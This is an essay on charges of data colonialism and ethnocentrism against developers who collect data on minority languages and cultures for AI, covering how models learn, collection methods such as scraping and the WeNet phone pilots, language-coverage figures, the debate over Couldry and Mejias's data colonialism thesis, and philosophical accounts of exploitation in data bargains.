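# Data colonialism and ethnocentrism in building diversity-aware technology

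## How communities' language and culture become data for AI

Critics bring charges of data colonialism and ethnocentrism against developers who gather data from many peoples to build AI systems for them. Data colonialism is the thesis that taking data from people for profit or power continues, or resembles, the colonial taking of land and labour. Ethnocentrism means treating one's own culture as the norm by which to describe, measure or design for others. The phrase "unwritten language" is a small example of ethnocentrism because it describes a language by its lack of something that European languages have. *Must NLP be Extractive?*, by Steven Bird, lists the phrase first among the ways Westerners judge minorities deficient by Western norms. Bird is a linguist and computer scientist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch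 of computing that deals with human language.

Many of the developers who face these charges mean well. They want to build diversity-aware technology, meaning systems that represent or use differences between people, languages and cultures instead of averaging them out. One example is WeNet, a research project with European Union funding. *Leveraging or Exploiting?* (2022), by project members Helm, De Götzen and colleagues, describes the platform they wanted, which would connect a person who has a question with someone whose traits and skills differ from their own. Most social platforms match similar people. Such a system needs data about how people differ, and much of that data has to come from places where the lead developers do not live. The dispute is over when collecting it benefits the people who live there and when it exploits them.

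### How a model learns from data

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers with random values. Developers cut a large amount of text into short pieces (words or parts of words) and run it through the model. At every point, the model assigns a probability to each piece that might come next. If the piece that did come next had probability p, the training program records a penalty of −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. The program then shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After billions of pieces, the numbers encode whatever regularities made the text easier to predict, including spelling and grammar, but also facts, manners and what people eat for breakfast. These regularities come from the people who wrote the text, and nobody enters them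 by hand.

Because the program adds up penalties over the whole collection, a language counts roughly in proportion to its share of the collection. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models, reports that English made up 41.06% of pages in one 2026 snapshot of the web, German 5.98%, Simplified Chinese 4.99% and Korean 0.84%. A model trained on those proportions would train on nearly fifty English pages for every Korean one, though English has only about nineteen times as many speakers. German, with 135 million speakers, has a larger share than Chinese, with 1.1 billion. Developers can correct for this by giving some languages extra weight, but only if text in those languages is available.

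Other systems learn in a similar way from other material. A speech recogniser usually needs recordings with matching transcripts, a translation system needs sentences with matching translations, and a platform like WeNet needs records of what people do.

### Three routes of collection

The cheapest way to collect a community's language is to copy what people have already put online. According to *CORTEX* (2026), a project for organising web archives, the Common Crawl foundation publishes an archive of web pages that anyone may use free of charge, even commercially. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which covers building Portuguese models, describes the usual next steps: software extracts the text from each page, predicts its language, and removes low-quality pages and duplicates. If the software gets the language wrong, the page drops out of its own language's collection. The classifier that *CORTEX*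 uses correctly identifies 98.4% of Chinese texts and practically all English ones in a standard test, but *M-GATE* warns that such tools probably undercount Khmer, Tigrinya, Assamese and Dzongkha.

No one asks the writers for permission at any step. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) notes that much of the web carries no explicit licence for reuse. Its Dutch team searched seven web crawls for pages whose code marks a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission to reuse. They kept eight languages, all European except Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch.

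For languages with few websites, researchers have fallen back on religious translations and government proceedings. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, calls this practice extractive. Extraction means taking data from a community while control and most of the benefit go elsewhere. Marivate is referring to the early collections of 2014 to 2018, when speakers had no say in how researchers used, licensed or deployed their languages.

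The second route is to pay or ask people to record, translate or label material. *Low-Resource, High-Impact* (Artemova, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of a 2025 translation competition recruited people, settled questions of dialect and script, and had English texts translated into Bhojpuri, Kenyan Maasai, Serbian and Egyptian Arabic. The resulting Maasai text is still about subjects chosen by English writers. Speech projects can avoid this. The Indian group AI4Bharat recorded people of different ages, genders and professions in 22 languages for IndicVoices, in order to capture slang and local idiom, according to Tech Policy Press' *Local AI Research Groups are Preserving Non-English Languages in the Digital Age*. Contributors on this route know that their data is being collected, which makes consent possible, but the terms may still be unfair. Marivate points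 to poorly paid workers in Africa who filter toxic text and rate answers for AI systems that companies sell worldwide.

The third way to collect this data is through phones. In WeNet's pilot studies, university students filled in a long survey, then ran an app called I-Log that collected their phone's sensor data and location and interrupted them with questions about their day. Finally, they tried out a chat application. *Diversity and Neocolonialism in Big Data Research* (Helm, de Götzen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the aim was to learn "social practices", the routines that many members of a community share. People find it harder to see what they are giving away when the data is their behaviour. Some Indian students wrote to ask whether the real purpose was surveillance.

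The pilots ran in China, Denmark, Britain, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia and Paraguay. Helm and colleagues use Global North and Global South as shorthand for richer countries and for poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones. The terms refer more to power than to geography. The paper treats Paraguay, India and Mexico as Global South, though only Paraguay lies south of the equator. Funding reflected this difference in power, as European sites had full funding to design and run their pilots while the others had little or none.

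### How many languages, and how few that AI serves

Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* listed 7,164 living languages in 2024. ScienceAlert's *A Forgotten Wave of Extinction May Have Erased Thousands of Human Languages* (2026) gave a figure of about 7,500 spoken and signed languages. Counts differ partly because the line between a language and a dialect is a matter of judgement. According to Ethnologue, 23 languages account for more than half of the world's population, and roughly 40% of all languages are endangered.

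Bird divides the world's languages into some 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling and widespread literacy, and some 6,500 oral ones, which people pass on by speech. The figures come from *Centering the Speech Community* (2024), which Bird wrote with Dean Yibarbuk, a senior Aboriginal elder.

| Group | Languages | Median number of speakers, by subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 490 | 277,000 (languages of education) to 263 million (international languages) |
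| Oral, children still learn them | 5,241 | 2,800 (threatened) to 34,100 (developing) |
| Oral, children no longer learn them | 1,437 | 12 (nearly extinct) to 1,500 (shifting) |

About a quarter of the languages counted as "oral" have some writing. The oral group includes 1,637 "developing" languages, which already have some standard written literature on the scale that Bird and Yibarbuk use, though few people read it.

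AI reaches a small share of the world's languages. *Diversity and Language Technology* (Helm, Bella and colleagues, 2023) put the share with AI-based technology at 2 to 3%. *Zuse* (2026), a model for European languages, was also tested on about 210 languages worldwide. It scored 85% or above in 115 of them and below 60% in 25. Among the weakest were languages written in N'Ko (West Africa), Ol Chiki (India) and Tifinagh (North Africa). Because of its European focus, Zuse is a poor guide to what the best systems can do, but most languages outside those 210 have no test at all. Marivate counts 2,144 languages in Africa, of which fewer than 80 appear in any benchmark. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found no complete list of supported languages in companies' documentation for the models it covered.

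An under-served language, often called "low-resource" in technical papers, is one for which little language technology works well. Such a language can have many speakers. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) reports only 10 models for Nigerian Pidgin, which has about 85 million speakers, on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million, most of them in Nigeria. Of the 6,003 languages in the study, 2,171 had no model. Some of those cluster in California and Queensland, so the gap does not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. These counts show only where somebody has made an effort to build a model, not whether the model works.

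The gap is also widening. Languages at the bottom gain about four models a year on average, while English has gained up to 50,000.

### Why developers want more languages

One obvious reason companies collect data in more languages is to reach more people. Bird cites Meta's project No Language Left Behind, which promised to connect people in their native languages, and a Google speech model meant for the thousand most-spoken languages. Occhini and colleagues make a humanitarian case, citing UNESCO's figure that 40% of the world's people cannot get an education in a language they speak or understand. They expect similar exclusion from health care and public services if AI works only in a few languages. They also argue that effort is better spent on unserved languages, where it creates a new ability, than on one more English model, which adds little. Researchers have a further motive to collect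 data because funders and reviewers increasingly judge a scientific project by the size of its datasets, as Helm and colleagues note with some discomfort.

Bird thinks the goal is wrong for most of the 7,000 languages. He argues that speakers of an oral language do not look things up in it; they ask an elder. They deal with the outside world in a "contact language", often a regional variety of English or another institutional language, and translation and speech recognition would help them in that language. He recommends supporting the 500 institutional languages in all their local varieties and treating the others differently.

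The two positions are closer than they sound. Occhini and colleagues say that their index measures whether technology for a language is feasible, and that only direct engagement with speakers can establish whether they want it. Both positions favour more work on Nigerian Pidgin, which serves as a contact language. They differ on vernaculars with a few thousand speakers. Bird's view of these rests heavily on long work in a few communities, and other communities may want something else.

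### Collecting before AI

Outsiders were collecting languages long before computers could process them. In 1890 the American anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes took a phonograph to Maine and recorded Passamaquoddy songs and stories on wax cylinders, among the earliest field recordings of any people. Franz Boas, a founder of anthropology in the United States, is the source of the term "Boasian trilogy", which Bird and Yibarbuk use for a set of texts, a dictionary and a grammar for each language. Linguists in this tradition preferred careful speech from one person at a time, with no mixing of languages. Bird and Yibarbuk argue that much computational work inherited these preferences, although mixing languages is normal in these communities.

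Missionaries also collected language data, and their work still shapes the field. SIL International, the Christian non-profit behind *Ethnologue*, first issued the catalogue in 1951, according to the University of Oregon's *Ethnologue* guide, so the standard count of the world's languages comes from a religious organisation. Occhini and colleagues found that whether a language has a Bible translation helps predict how many AI models it has, as do its number of speakers and the amount of data it has in two large collections. Bible translations give developers the same verses in hundreds of languages, which they can use to train translation systems. But the translations may also just show which languages outsiders had already reached, and the correlation cannot separate these explanations.

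Other scientists collected biological samples from communities, much as linguists collected words. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University drew blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American people of the Grand Canyon, for a study of diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and in 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the blood to settle the lawsuits that followed. Researchers use the terms "helicopter" or "parachute" science for the wider pattern in which visitors from a richer institution collect what they need and leave, doing almost nothing to help solve local problems or build local research capacity. Helm and colleagues worry that publicly funded data projects repeat this pattern. Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, writes that after generations of exploitation, Indigenous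 people often respond badly to the idea that their languages are data for the taking.

### Leveraging or exploiting

In the title of their 2022 paper, Helm and colleagues raise the central question of whether a project leverages people's diversity or exploits it. Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when they consent and gain something. Much therefore depends on who decides what data to collect and why.

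Paternalism is deciding for others what they could decide for themselves, in the name of their good. Bird's own early work comes close to this. He arrived in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, in 2016 hoping to collect a million words of Kunwinjku, a language of about 2,000 speakers, and to equip it with the usual technologies. He and Yibarbuk report that over three years and six workshops, nobody expressed a need for machine translation. People wanted help passing knowledge on to children and newcomers.

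In co-design, the people a technology affects share in decisions about it from the start. WeNet's Mexican researchers built their first study around obesity, a problem that local students cared about, and recruited many participants. But the European technical partners had assumed that students would have newer phones than many of them owned, and some had to borrow one or drop out.

Data sovereignty is a people's right to govern how data about them, their land and their culture is collected, owned and used. Bird later worked in this spirit at Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people, where he recorded eight guided tours in Kunwinjku. A senior elder approved the route, the guides received the standard rate for cultural work, and the recordings stay private, for use only in the community. Such a corpus protects its speakers well but is useless for training a large model.

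Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a project is fair. Philosophers can work out what would make a bargain unfair, but not how often unfair bargains occur. Researchers can inspect datasets and designs to see whose words were included and whose categories organise them, and can run experiments to test whether a finished system favours one culture. They can learn what speakers want through interviews and fieldwork, usually with small groups. Project teams can describe from the inside how decisions were made, but they have an interest in looking good. Licences and laws show which rights a community could enforce if it had the means.

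## The claim that data collection is a form of colonialism, and its critics

People who call data collection colonial compare the work of today's technology companies with the European conquest of other continents. This comparison can reveal what developers and users take for granted, such as the idea that a public web page is free to copy. But it cannot measure how much anyone has lost or prove that the same harms will follow.

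### From cultural imperialism to data colonialism

The idea is older than the web. In *Mass Communication and American Empire* (1969), the American media scholar Herbert Schiller argued that poorer countries came under the influence of powerful ones, above all the United States, because they had to import communication equipment and media. His book became a starting point for the theory of cultural imperialism.

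*Colonialismo digital* (García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, 2026) reviews 51 academic works on "digital colonialism" and traces the phrase to two writers. Leslie Regan used it in 2000 to describe the power of transnational companies over a global market, and Melinda Robins asked in 2002 whether the internet would change colonial inequalities in Senegal or reproduce them.

Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, credits digital rights activists from the Global South, as well as academics, with developing the idea. The activists spent a decade working it out and spreading it, which he thinks helps explain why lawyers, computer scientists and anthropologists arrived at similar theories at about the same time.

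The geographers Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi (2016) introduced the term "data colonialism" in *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession: New metaphors for daily data*. They borrowed the idea of "accumulation by dispossession" from another geographer, David Harvey, who used it to describe how capital grows by taking things from people rather than by employing them. They argued that companies' lopsided capture of data is a case of this and turns everyday life into a commodity. They offered the term as a metaphor.

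Nick Couldry, a media sociologist in London, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar in New York State, also use the term "data colonialism", but they mean it literally. Most of the later dispute is about their version.

### The argument, premise by premise

Couldry and Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), define data colonialism as an emerging order that appropriates human life so that companies can continuously extract data from it for profit. They use "data" in a narrower sense than usual. A shopping list counts if it is in a phone app rather than on paper, because it then passes into a company's system, where the company can combine it with other people's lists and make money from the result.

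Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The lasting function of colonialism was to seize resources on a vast scale and to make the seizure seem natural. Its methods varied.
2. Companies now seize a new resource, human life in the form of data, on a comparable scale.
3. Companies are also helping to build a social order in which this seizure seems natural.
4. Therefore what companies do with data is a new stage of colonialism.

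The claim that data collection is a form of colonialism depends largely on defining colonialism by its function. Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, say they use the word to name "an actual reality". They can say so because they define conquest, slavery and settlement as methods of colonialism, and a new stage may have new methods. Anyone who thinks colonialism must involve force or foreign rule can accept everything they report about data and still reject the conclusion.

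Couldry and Mejias defend the definition with economic history. Plantation owners pioneered ways of controlling and accounting for workers, and profits from the colonies helped to pay for industrialisation, so colonialism helped to shape capitalism. They expect data to play a similar part in some later form of capitalism. The history supports a close tie between the two systems, but it does not show that every new expansion of capitalism is colonial.

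One objection to the claim that companies seize a resource is that data, unlike land, can be used by any number of parties without being used up, as Mejias and Couldry (2024) concede in *Data Grab*. A farmer whose field a colonist takes can no longer farm it, but a speaker whose recordings a company copies still has the language. The speaker does lose control over the copy, a share of whatever it earns, and perhaps the chance to build a rival product. These losses can be serious, but they are unlike the loss of a field. Mejias and Couldry reply that extraction is only the first step and should be judged by the social order that grows out of it.

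They also reject the slogan that data is the new oil. Oil exists whether or not anyone drills for it, but companies have to arrange people's lives so that they produce data. One of their examples is the Irish novelist Sally Rooney, whose doctors told her to drink more water after she had fainted several times. She installed an app to remind her, and wrote that she had "contracted out" a function of her body to software.

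Mejias and Couldry compare the Requerimiento of 1513 with early terms of service for Google's Chrome browser to show how a seizure comes to seem natural. Spanish conquistadors read the Requerimiento aloud in Spanish to people who did not know the language, ordering them to submit or face war and enslavement. The Chrome terms gave Google a permanent and irrevocable licence over whatever users posted through its services. Mejias and Couldry acknowledge that Google will not enslave anyone, but in both cases formal assent is obtained from people who do not understand what they are agreeing to. In 2023 Google updated its privacy policy to let it train AI models on publicly available information, and nobody had to click anything to accept the change.

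Colonial powers also used terra nullius ("nobody's land") to claim inhabited territory. Magalhães and Couldry (2025), in *Human life as terra nullius*, examine the patents on Facebook's early technology and argue that the company treated social life in the same way. Earlier technocrats who tried to remake society had a picture of what it should be, they argue, but Facebook had none and turned people's relationships into a map that it could read and control. They call this "socially blind engineering". Patents are good evidence of how a system works but weaker evidence of what its makers thought, and these come from a single company. Terra nullius still fits the scraping of web pages for language models well, because a developer who copies every page that lacks a licence treats those pages as if they had no owner.

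### Explore, expand, exploit, exterminate

In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry divide colonialism into four stages, a scheme they take from strategy video games. European crowns and trading companies explored for places they could control. They expanded by founding colonies, where they took labour and resources by force. They exploited the colonies through trade that sent the wealth home. They exterminated those who resisted, along with their ways of life.

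On this account, technology companies explore and expand into friendships, homes, health records and commutes. They exploit what they find by turning it into advertising, profiles and trained algorithms.

Extermination is the hardest part of the scheme to apply, and Mejias and Couldry admit that the picture here "is more complex". They compare economic forms of destruction, such as the cheap British cotton that ruined Indian spinners and weavers, with the way dominant technology companies squeeze out competitors. They describe economic and cultural extermination through data as among the "potential consequences", but "exterminate" is much too strong a word for a forecast. For small languages, the more immediate danger may be that developers collect no data at all. If AI works only in larger neighbouring languages, speakers have one more reason to switch to them.

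Mejias and Couldry's forecast has another weakness. They write that we need only consult the historical record to preview the long-term effects of data colonialism, which would follow if it had the same causes as historical colonialism. But many of the worst effects of colonialism came from armed force and from the loss of land that people needed for food, and neither has a close counterpart in a phone app.

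The colonial parallel most relevant to diversity-aware technology concerns good intentions. Proponents of the claim argue that colonisers always needed a "civilising" story to cover what they took. The New England Company, founded in 1649 with the chemist Robert Boyle as its first president, ran schools and had the Bible translated into native languages in British colonies. In early twentieth-century Madras, the British electrical grid powered hospitals, trams and cinemas, but also weapons factories and electrified prison fences. Residents benefited from a system that served someone else's purposes. So the benefit a translation tool brings to a community does not settle whether the project is extractive, because extractive projects have often brought benefits.

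### Two theses under one name

Writers use "data colonialism" and "digital colonialism" for two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The universal thesis is that companies colonise users everywhere, in London as well as Lagos. The North–South thesis is that old colonial relations between particular countries continue, now partly through data.

Couldry and Mejias (2021) hold the universal thesis in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, arguing that the new appropriation can occur "potentially anywhere (since human life is everywhere)". They add that it does most damage where it overlaps with the legacy of the old colonialism, so they also accept much of the North–South thesis.

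The sociologist Michael Kwet defends the North–South thesis. In *Digital colonialism*, he describes how large American companies have gained control over business, labour, social media and entertainment in the Global South. His earlier work, much of it on South Africa, traces this power to centralised ownership of software, hardware and network connections. Couldry and Mejias object that he says little about Chinese companies in Africa. The media scholar Mirca Madianou uses a still narrower term, "technocolonialism", for the use of data on refugees and other recipients of humanitarian aid.

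Toussaint Nothias studies a standard example, Facebook's Free Basics, which let people in poorer countries use certain online services without paying for mobile data. In NYU's interview *Digital Power Dynamics*, he cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s finding that technical faults led to charges for some users, totalling about $7.8 million a month over the year from July 2020. He spent months checking the programme's availability country by country through a VPN (software that makes a computer appear to be somewhere else) just to learn where it operated. A user in Norway does not face this combination of dependence, small print and secrecy, and the thesis that data colonialism is universal does not adequately account for the difference.

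García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo distinguish three uses of "digital colonialism" in the literature and recommend keeping the term for only one of them.

| Use | Who colonises | Whom they colonise | Recommended name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical | Technology companies | Users | Data extractivism |
| Sequential (a new stage) | Technology companies | States and institutions | Digital coloniality |
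| Continuist | Dominant powers | Historically colonised countries | Digital colonialism |

In the sequential sense of the term, a former imperial power can itself become a colony, and some authors already describe Spain as one. The reviewers classify the 2019 work of Couldry and Mejias as "metaphorical", a label the two reject. They argue that the work proceeds by drawing parallels, and that a parallel between companies and conquistadors is still an analogy even if Couldry and Mejias insist it is real. The review is limited to works in English and Spanish that contain the exact phrase "digital colonialism".

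If the universal thesis is right, a company does the same kind of wrong whether it scrapes a Danish blog or a Quechua one. On the North–South thesis, scraping the Quechua blog is worse, or is the only colonial case. Couldry and Mejias also include the profit motive in their definition of data, and say they oppose using data exclusively for profit without public control, not data collection as such. Many collectors of data in under-served languages are universities and charities, so their work falls under the universal thesis only if companies end up using the results. This is common enough, because companies can also use a corpus released under an open licence.

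### Violence and variety

The media scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord concluded in 2019 that the spread of data collection is not colonial, because its methods are not marked by the brutal physical violence of colonial conquest, which killed millions of people. They thought the term "data extractivism" described the exploitation correctly without claiming that it is colonialism.

Couldry and Mejias reply that violence was only one part of colonialism. As colonial relations matured, other methods took its place, including law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. They also refuse to speak of a new slavery, citing the nineteenth-century abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who complained about people who called every bad thing slavery. Their reply establishes that colonialism can continue without much bloodshed, but it is less convincing about how colonialism begins. They compare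 today's events with the original seizure of land, the stage at which force mattered most, since it explains why the colonised could not simply refuse.

They do give a different reason why people cannot refuse now, which is that work, shopping and friendship all run through similar systems, so one person who deletes an app changes nothing. In a 2024 interview with Anna D'Alton, they also pointed to poorly paid workers in the Philippines who watch traumatic videos so that others need not see them. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo go further and find physical violence in the mines and waste dumps at either end of the supply chain. But these harms come from labour and mining, so they are better evidence for the North–South thesis than for the claim that data collection is itself violent.

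Other critics think the theory understates the differences between users. Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré, who study data politics in the Global South, warned in 2019 against "data universalism", the assumption that datafication (the conversion of life into data) works the same way everywhere. They ask whether it changes with inequality, geography, class, race and culture. Segura and Waisbord added that datafication unfolds differently in Latin America than in Europe and North America because the region's digital infrastructure is weaker.

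Couldry and Mejias answer by distinguishing two generalisations. They think companies make the same sweeping claims about data all over the world, but they deny that the results are the same everywhere. On infrastructure, they note that China reached intense datafication in less than half a century, and that American companies are building the connections that other regions lack.

This is a fair defence of general theory, but the theory leaves out many of the people whom language projects concern. A speaker of Kunwinjku in a settlement of 50 people leaves little data online for platforms to collect. The relevant outsider there is a researcher making recordings, and Couldry and Mejias write little about researchers.

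### How wide the word "colonialism" can stretch

In *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, Stefano Calzati (2021) calls the theory's conception of colonialism "essentialist", meaning that it gives colonialism one fixed nature and neglects the material history behind particular cases. He says the same of its conceptions of the self and of the data industry, and uses China as an example. Couldry and Mejias count China as the second centre of data colonialism, beside the West. It fits the theory awkwardly because foreign powers once forced unequal treaties on it, and its own companies now collect data on its own citizens under its own government. Calzati would rather researchers used ethnography to find out how datafication works in each place.

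Couldry and Mejias find it "curious" that anyone should take a general observation for a colonising move. Elsewhere they present data colonialism as a variety of colonialism, on a par with the plantation and settler varieties. Their definition is still very wide. The English landlords who enclosed common fields also took a resource on a large scale and made the taking seem natural, yet few historians would call enclosure colonialism.

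Antonio Casilli, a sociologist of digital labour, proposed a stricter test in 2017. He argued that anyone who says a practice reproduces colonial patterns should first look for the creation of Western-style institutions in former colonies, the adoption of a coloniser's language, and the replacement of local systems of knowledge and work by Western ones. Casilli meant the test as a warning against loose claims of colonialism, and it gives no clear result for most social media. Language technology fits it better. A clinic or school that comes to depend on AI in English or French, because the AI works badly in the local language, pushes people towards a coloniser's language, as Casilli describes.

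### Whether extraction is the right picture

Other critics think the theory is not decolonial enough. Decolonial thinkers hold that patterns of power from the colonial period outlived colonial rule. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called these patterns "coloniality" and argued that central to them was Europeans' belief that their own way of seeing was universal reason, which they used to dismiss every other. By this standard, Couldry and Mejias seem to treat decolonial thought as a minor theme and the extraction of resources as their main one. The practical worry is that a reader could accept everything they say about extraction and ask for a stronger privacy law without questioning the European claim to objectivity.

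Couldry and Mejias do discuss knowledge in their 2021 article, which quotes Quijano and compares the colonisers' confidence in Western reason with today's belief that only the largest possible collection of data can reveal how the world works. They add that people who fight data extraction must contest ways of knowing as well as technology. But their definition of data colonialism mentions only appropriation and profit, so the critics have a point that the argument depends more on those ideas than on knowledge.

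In *More than Extraction*, Catriona Gray (2023) calls the analogy between data and natural resources "inapt" and says it hides the colonial relations that datafication reproduces. She argues that data's power comes less from extracting value from people than from how systems of knowledge and systems of value affect each other. In migration control, the source of her examples, the categories officials use to sort migrants help decide who may move, work or stay. This can dispossess people even when nobody has made money from them. She would therefore study present colonial relations without relying on comparisons with the past.

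Couldry and Mejias had already rejected a similar charge from another critic, saying that their approach exposes such continuities instead of hiding them. By 2024 their position had moved closer to Gray's. In *Data Grab* they describe the effects of the two colonialisms as "compounded", with the new injustices making the old ones worse, and they prefer this description to a list of similarities and differences.

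In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a largely admiring review of *Data Grab*, the Yale legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2025) suggests that recording data is less like stealing a community's oil than like rebuilding a seafaring town without piers. On this view, the harm comes from the categories used to record the data, which the idea of extraction leaves out. This is a useful correction for language data, because a word list that forces a language into another language's categories could damage its speakers' interests even if they were paid in full for every entry and the project made no money.

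Arun also thinks Mejias and Couldry are too hopeful about law. Law enabled the original land grab, and today contract and trade-secret law let companies keep exclusive control of data they gathered without paying.

### Agency

Casilli also warns that careless talk of colonialism can place formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency", as though they had only ever been victims. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argued more broadly that scholars now apply "decolonisation" to so many things that the word explains little, and that they overlook how Africans have chosen, adapted and used modern ideas for their own ends. Applied to data, the objection would be that a Kenyan or Nigerian who records sentences for a speech project may have good reasons to do so.

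Nothias's history provides part of an answer, because it shows people in the Global South making the charge of colonialism themselves. In the academic literature, however, 36 of the 51 works that García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo reviewed had first authors at institutions in the Global North, though the reviewers note that Southern authors are even scarcer in most fields. Madianou describes how people resist technocolonialism. None of this shows that the theory correctly describes an individual contributor's choice, and only the contributors can say whether they felt they had one.

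Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on a workshop the Māori technologist Amber Craig gave at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026. Craig argued for action by comparing today's data and AI systems with the Doctrine of Discovery, the principle under which Christian European powers claimed lands they "discovered" even though people already lived there. She fears that companies will take Māori knowledge, make money from it offshore, and sell it back to Māori, promising to teach them about their own learning and genealogy.

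Craig's version avoids several of the objections to Couldry and Mejias. Colonial officials in New Zealand surveyed and mapped Māori land before it changed hands, and they surveyed families too. Collecting data was one of the steps by which people lost their land, so Craig doesn't need an analogy between data collection and land loss. As a remedy, she and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are working out how to bring back data about their land and water and host it on their own land. Hill's article gives no figures for the value that leaves Māori communities, so the economic part of Craig's claim remains a prediction.

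### Decolonial AI

Some researchers have responded to the criticism by proposing changes to their own field. In "Decolonial AI" (2020), Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac wrote about "algorithmic coloniality", the reproduction of colonial power structures by algorithms and the people who build them. They proposed that developers examine the assumptions in their technical work, learn from the people they usually set out to teach ("reverse tutelage"), and rebuild political community around AI. Couldry and Mejias describe this as a reform of the field's existing work on fairness, accountability and transparency, aimed at a narrower problem than data colonialism. Also in 2020, Sabelo Mhlambi argued that AI governance should draw on Ubuntu, an African conception of persons as members of a community in relation to one another.

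Couldry and Mejias want more drastic change. With a colleague they founded the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the countries that refused to join either bloc in the Cold War. It calls for boycotts of extractive technology, taxes on large technology companies to repair the damage they have done, and the return of data to the people who generated it. Reformers like Mohamed and his colleagues would give a language community a say in a developer's project, while the movement would give the community its data but might leave it without a developer.

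### What the comparison adds to a charge of unfairness

People can call a data project unfair without mentioning empire, for example because the collectors paid too little or hid their plans. That criticism concerns one bargain between two parties. The comparison with colonialism, in its North–South form, adds the history that shaped the bargain. It explains why one side has the computers, the lawyers and the dominant language, and why the other may distrust a polite request. It also draws attention to the combined effect of many projects, which could each pay contributors a reasonable fee and still leave a country dependent on foreign companies for every tool that works in its languages.

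Seeing data collection as colonial also changes the remedy. Higher pay would be enough if low pay were the only problem. But if the problem is that outsiders have decided for centuries what to collect, how to classify it and who may keep it, higher pay leaves most of it unsolved, and Craig's demand to hold the data at home makes sense.

The universal form of the thesis is less useful, at least for judging language projects. It describes a real imbalance between companies and users, but "exploitation" or "extraction" describes it too, without the dispute over violence.

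Neither form of the claim is enough to tell fair projects from unfair ones. A foreign university and a local start-up may use the same recorders, pay the same fee and release their corpora under the same licence, and a speaker cannot tell from the history of colonialism alone which of them is taking unfair advantage. That requires an account of what makes a gain unfair when both sides benefit.

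## When using a community's data counts as exploiting it

Philosophers usually discuss exploitation using examples such as sweatshops, price gouging or drug trials, but data projects raise the same question. A collector who lies to speakers or steals their recordings clearly wrongs them. It is harder to judge a bargain that both sides agree to and gain from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most philosophers think such a bargain can still exploit someone because it is unfair in some way, but they disagree about what makes it unfair.

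### Five hundred recordings

In a hypothetical case, a developer pays 500 speakers of an under-served language $10 each for an hour of recorded speech. Each speaker would have accepted any fee above $6, so she gains $4, and the 500 together gain $2,000. The developer pays $5,000 for a dataset it values at $105,000, so it gains $100,000. Everyone consents and nobody loses, but about 98% of the gain goes to the developer.

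Economists call the total gain, here $102,000, the social surplus. If the developer and the speakers as a group split it equally, the speakers would get $51,000, or $102 each. Each speaker's fee would be $108, which includes the $6 that the hour costs her. An equal split could also mean equal shares for all 501 people, counting the developer as one, and the fee would then be about $210.

Vrousalis (2017) argues in *Exploitation* that people can be exploited even when they consent and gain. Suppose two people live off common land and earn 5 units each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other, after which the owner earns 100 and the labourer 6. The labourer agreed to this and is better off than before, but an equal split would have given each of them 53. She is worse off only compared with how she should have been treated, so a theory of exploitation needs an account of how people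 should be treated.

Real projects seldom have such figures. A developer rarely knows what a dataset will earn, and few collectors ask speakers what an hour of their time is worth to them. Invented figures show where the theories disagree, but they are not evidence of how real developers behave.

### A fair price

Judging fairness by whether the surplus is split equally gives absurd results. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water and values staying alive at $1 million. The hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus and, by this test, exploits the seller. So the developer's 98% share does not prove that it exploits the speakers.

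In his 1996 book *Exploitation*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different test, which compares the actual price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side can take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. To judge a speech dataset this way, we would have to know what well-informed speakers could have charged if several developers had wanted their recordings.

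Whether a $10 fee is exploitative depends on facts the example leaves out. If ten thousand people speak the language equally well and would record for a little over $6, competition among them would push the fee down towards $6. By Wertheimer's test a fee of $10 would then be generous, despite the lopsided gains. But if the 500 are the last fluent speakers and three developers are bidding, the fee could rise towards $210, the most the dataset is worth per speaker, and paying them $10 would be exploitation.

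What the speakers know also matters. Suppose they think they are helping a university archive, but the developer plans a commercial product. Wertheimer's test rules out a price that depends on such ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it should not rule out every price that reflects unequal knowledge, since universities charge students for knowledge. A developer that has worked out which recordings are useful can reasonably earn something from that, but it cannot reasonably hide what the recordings are for.

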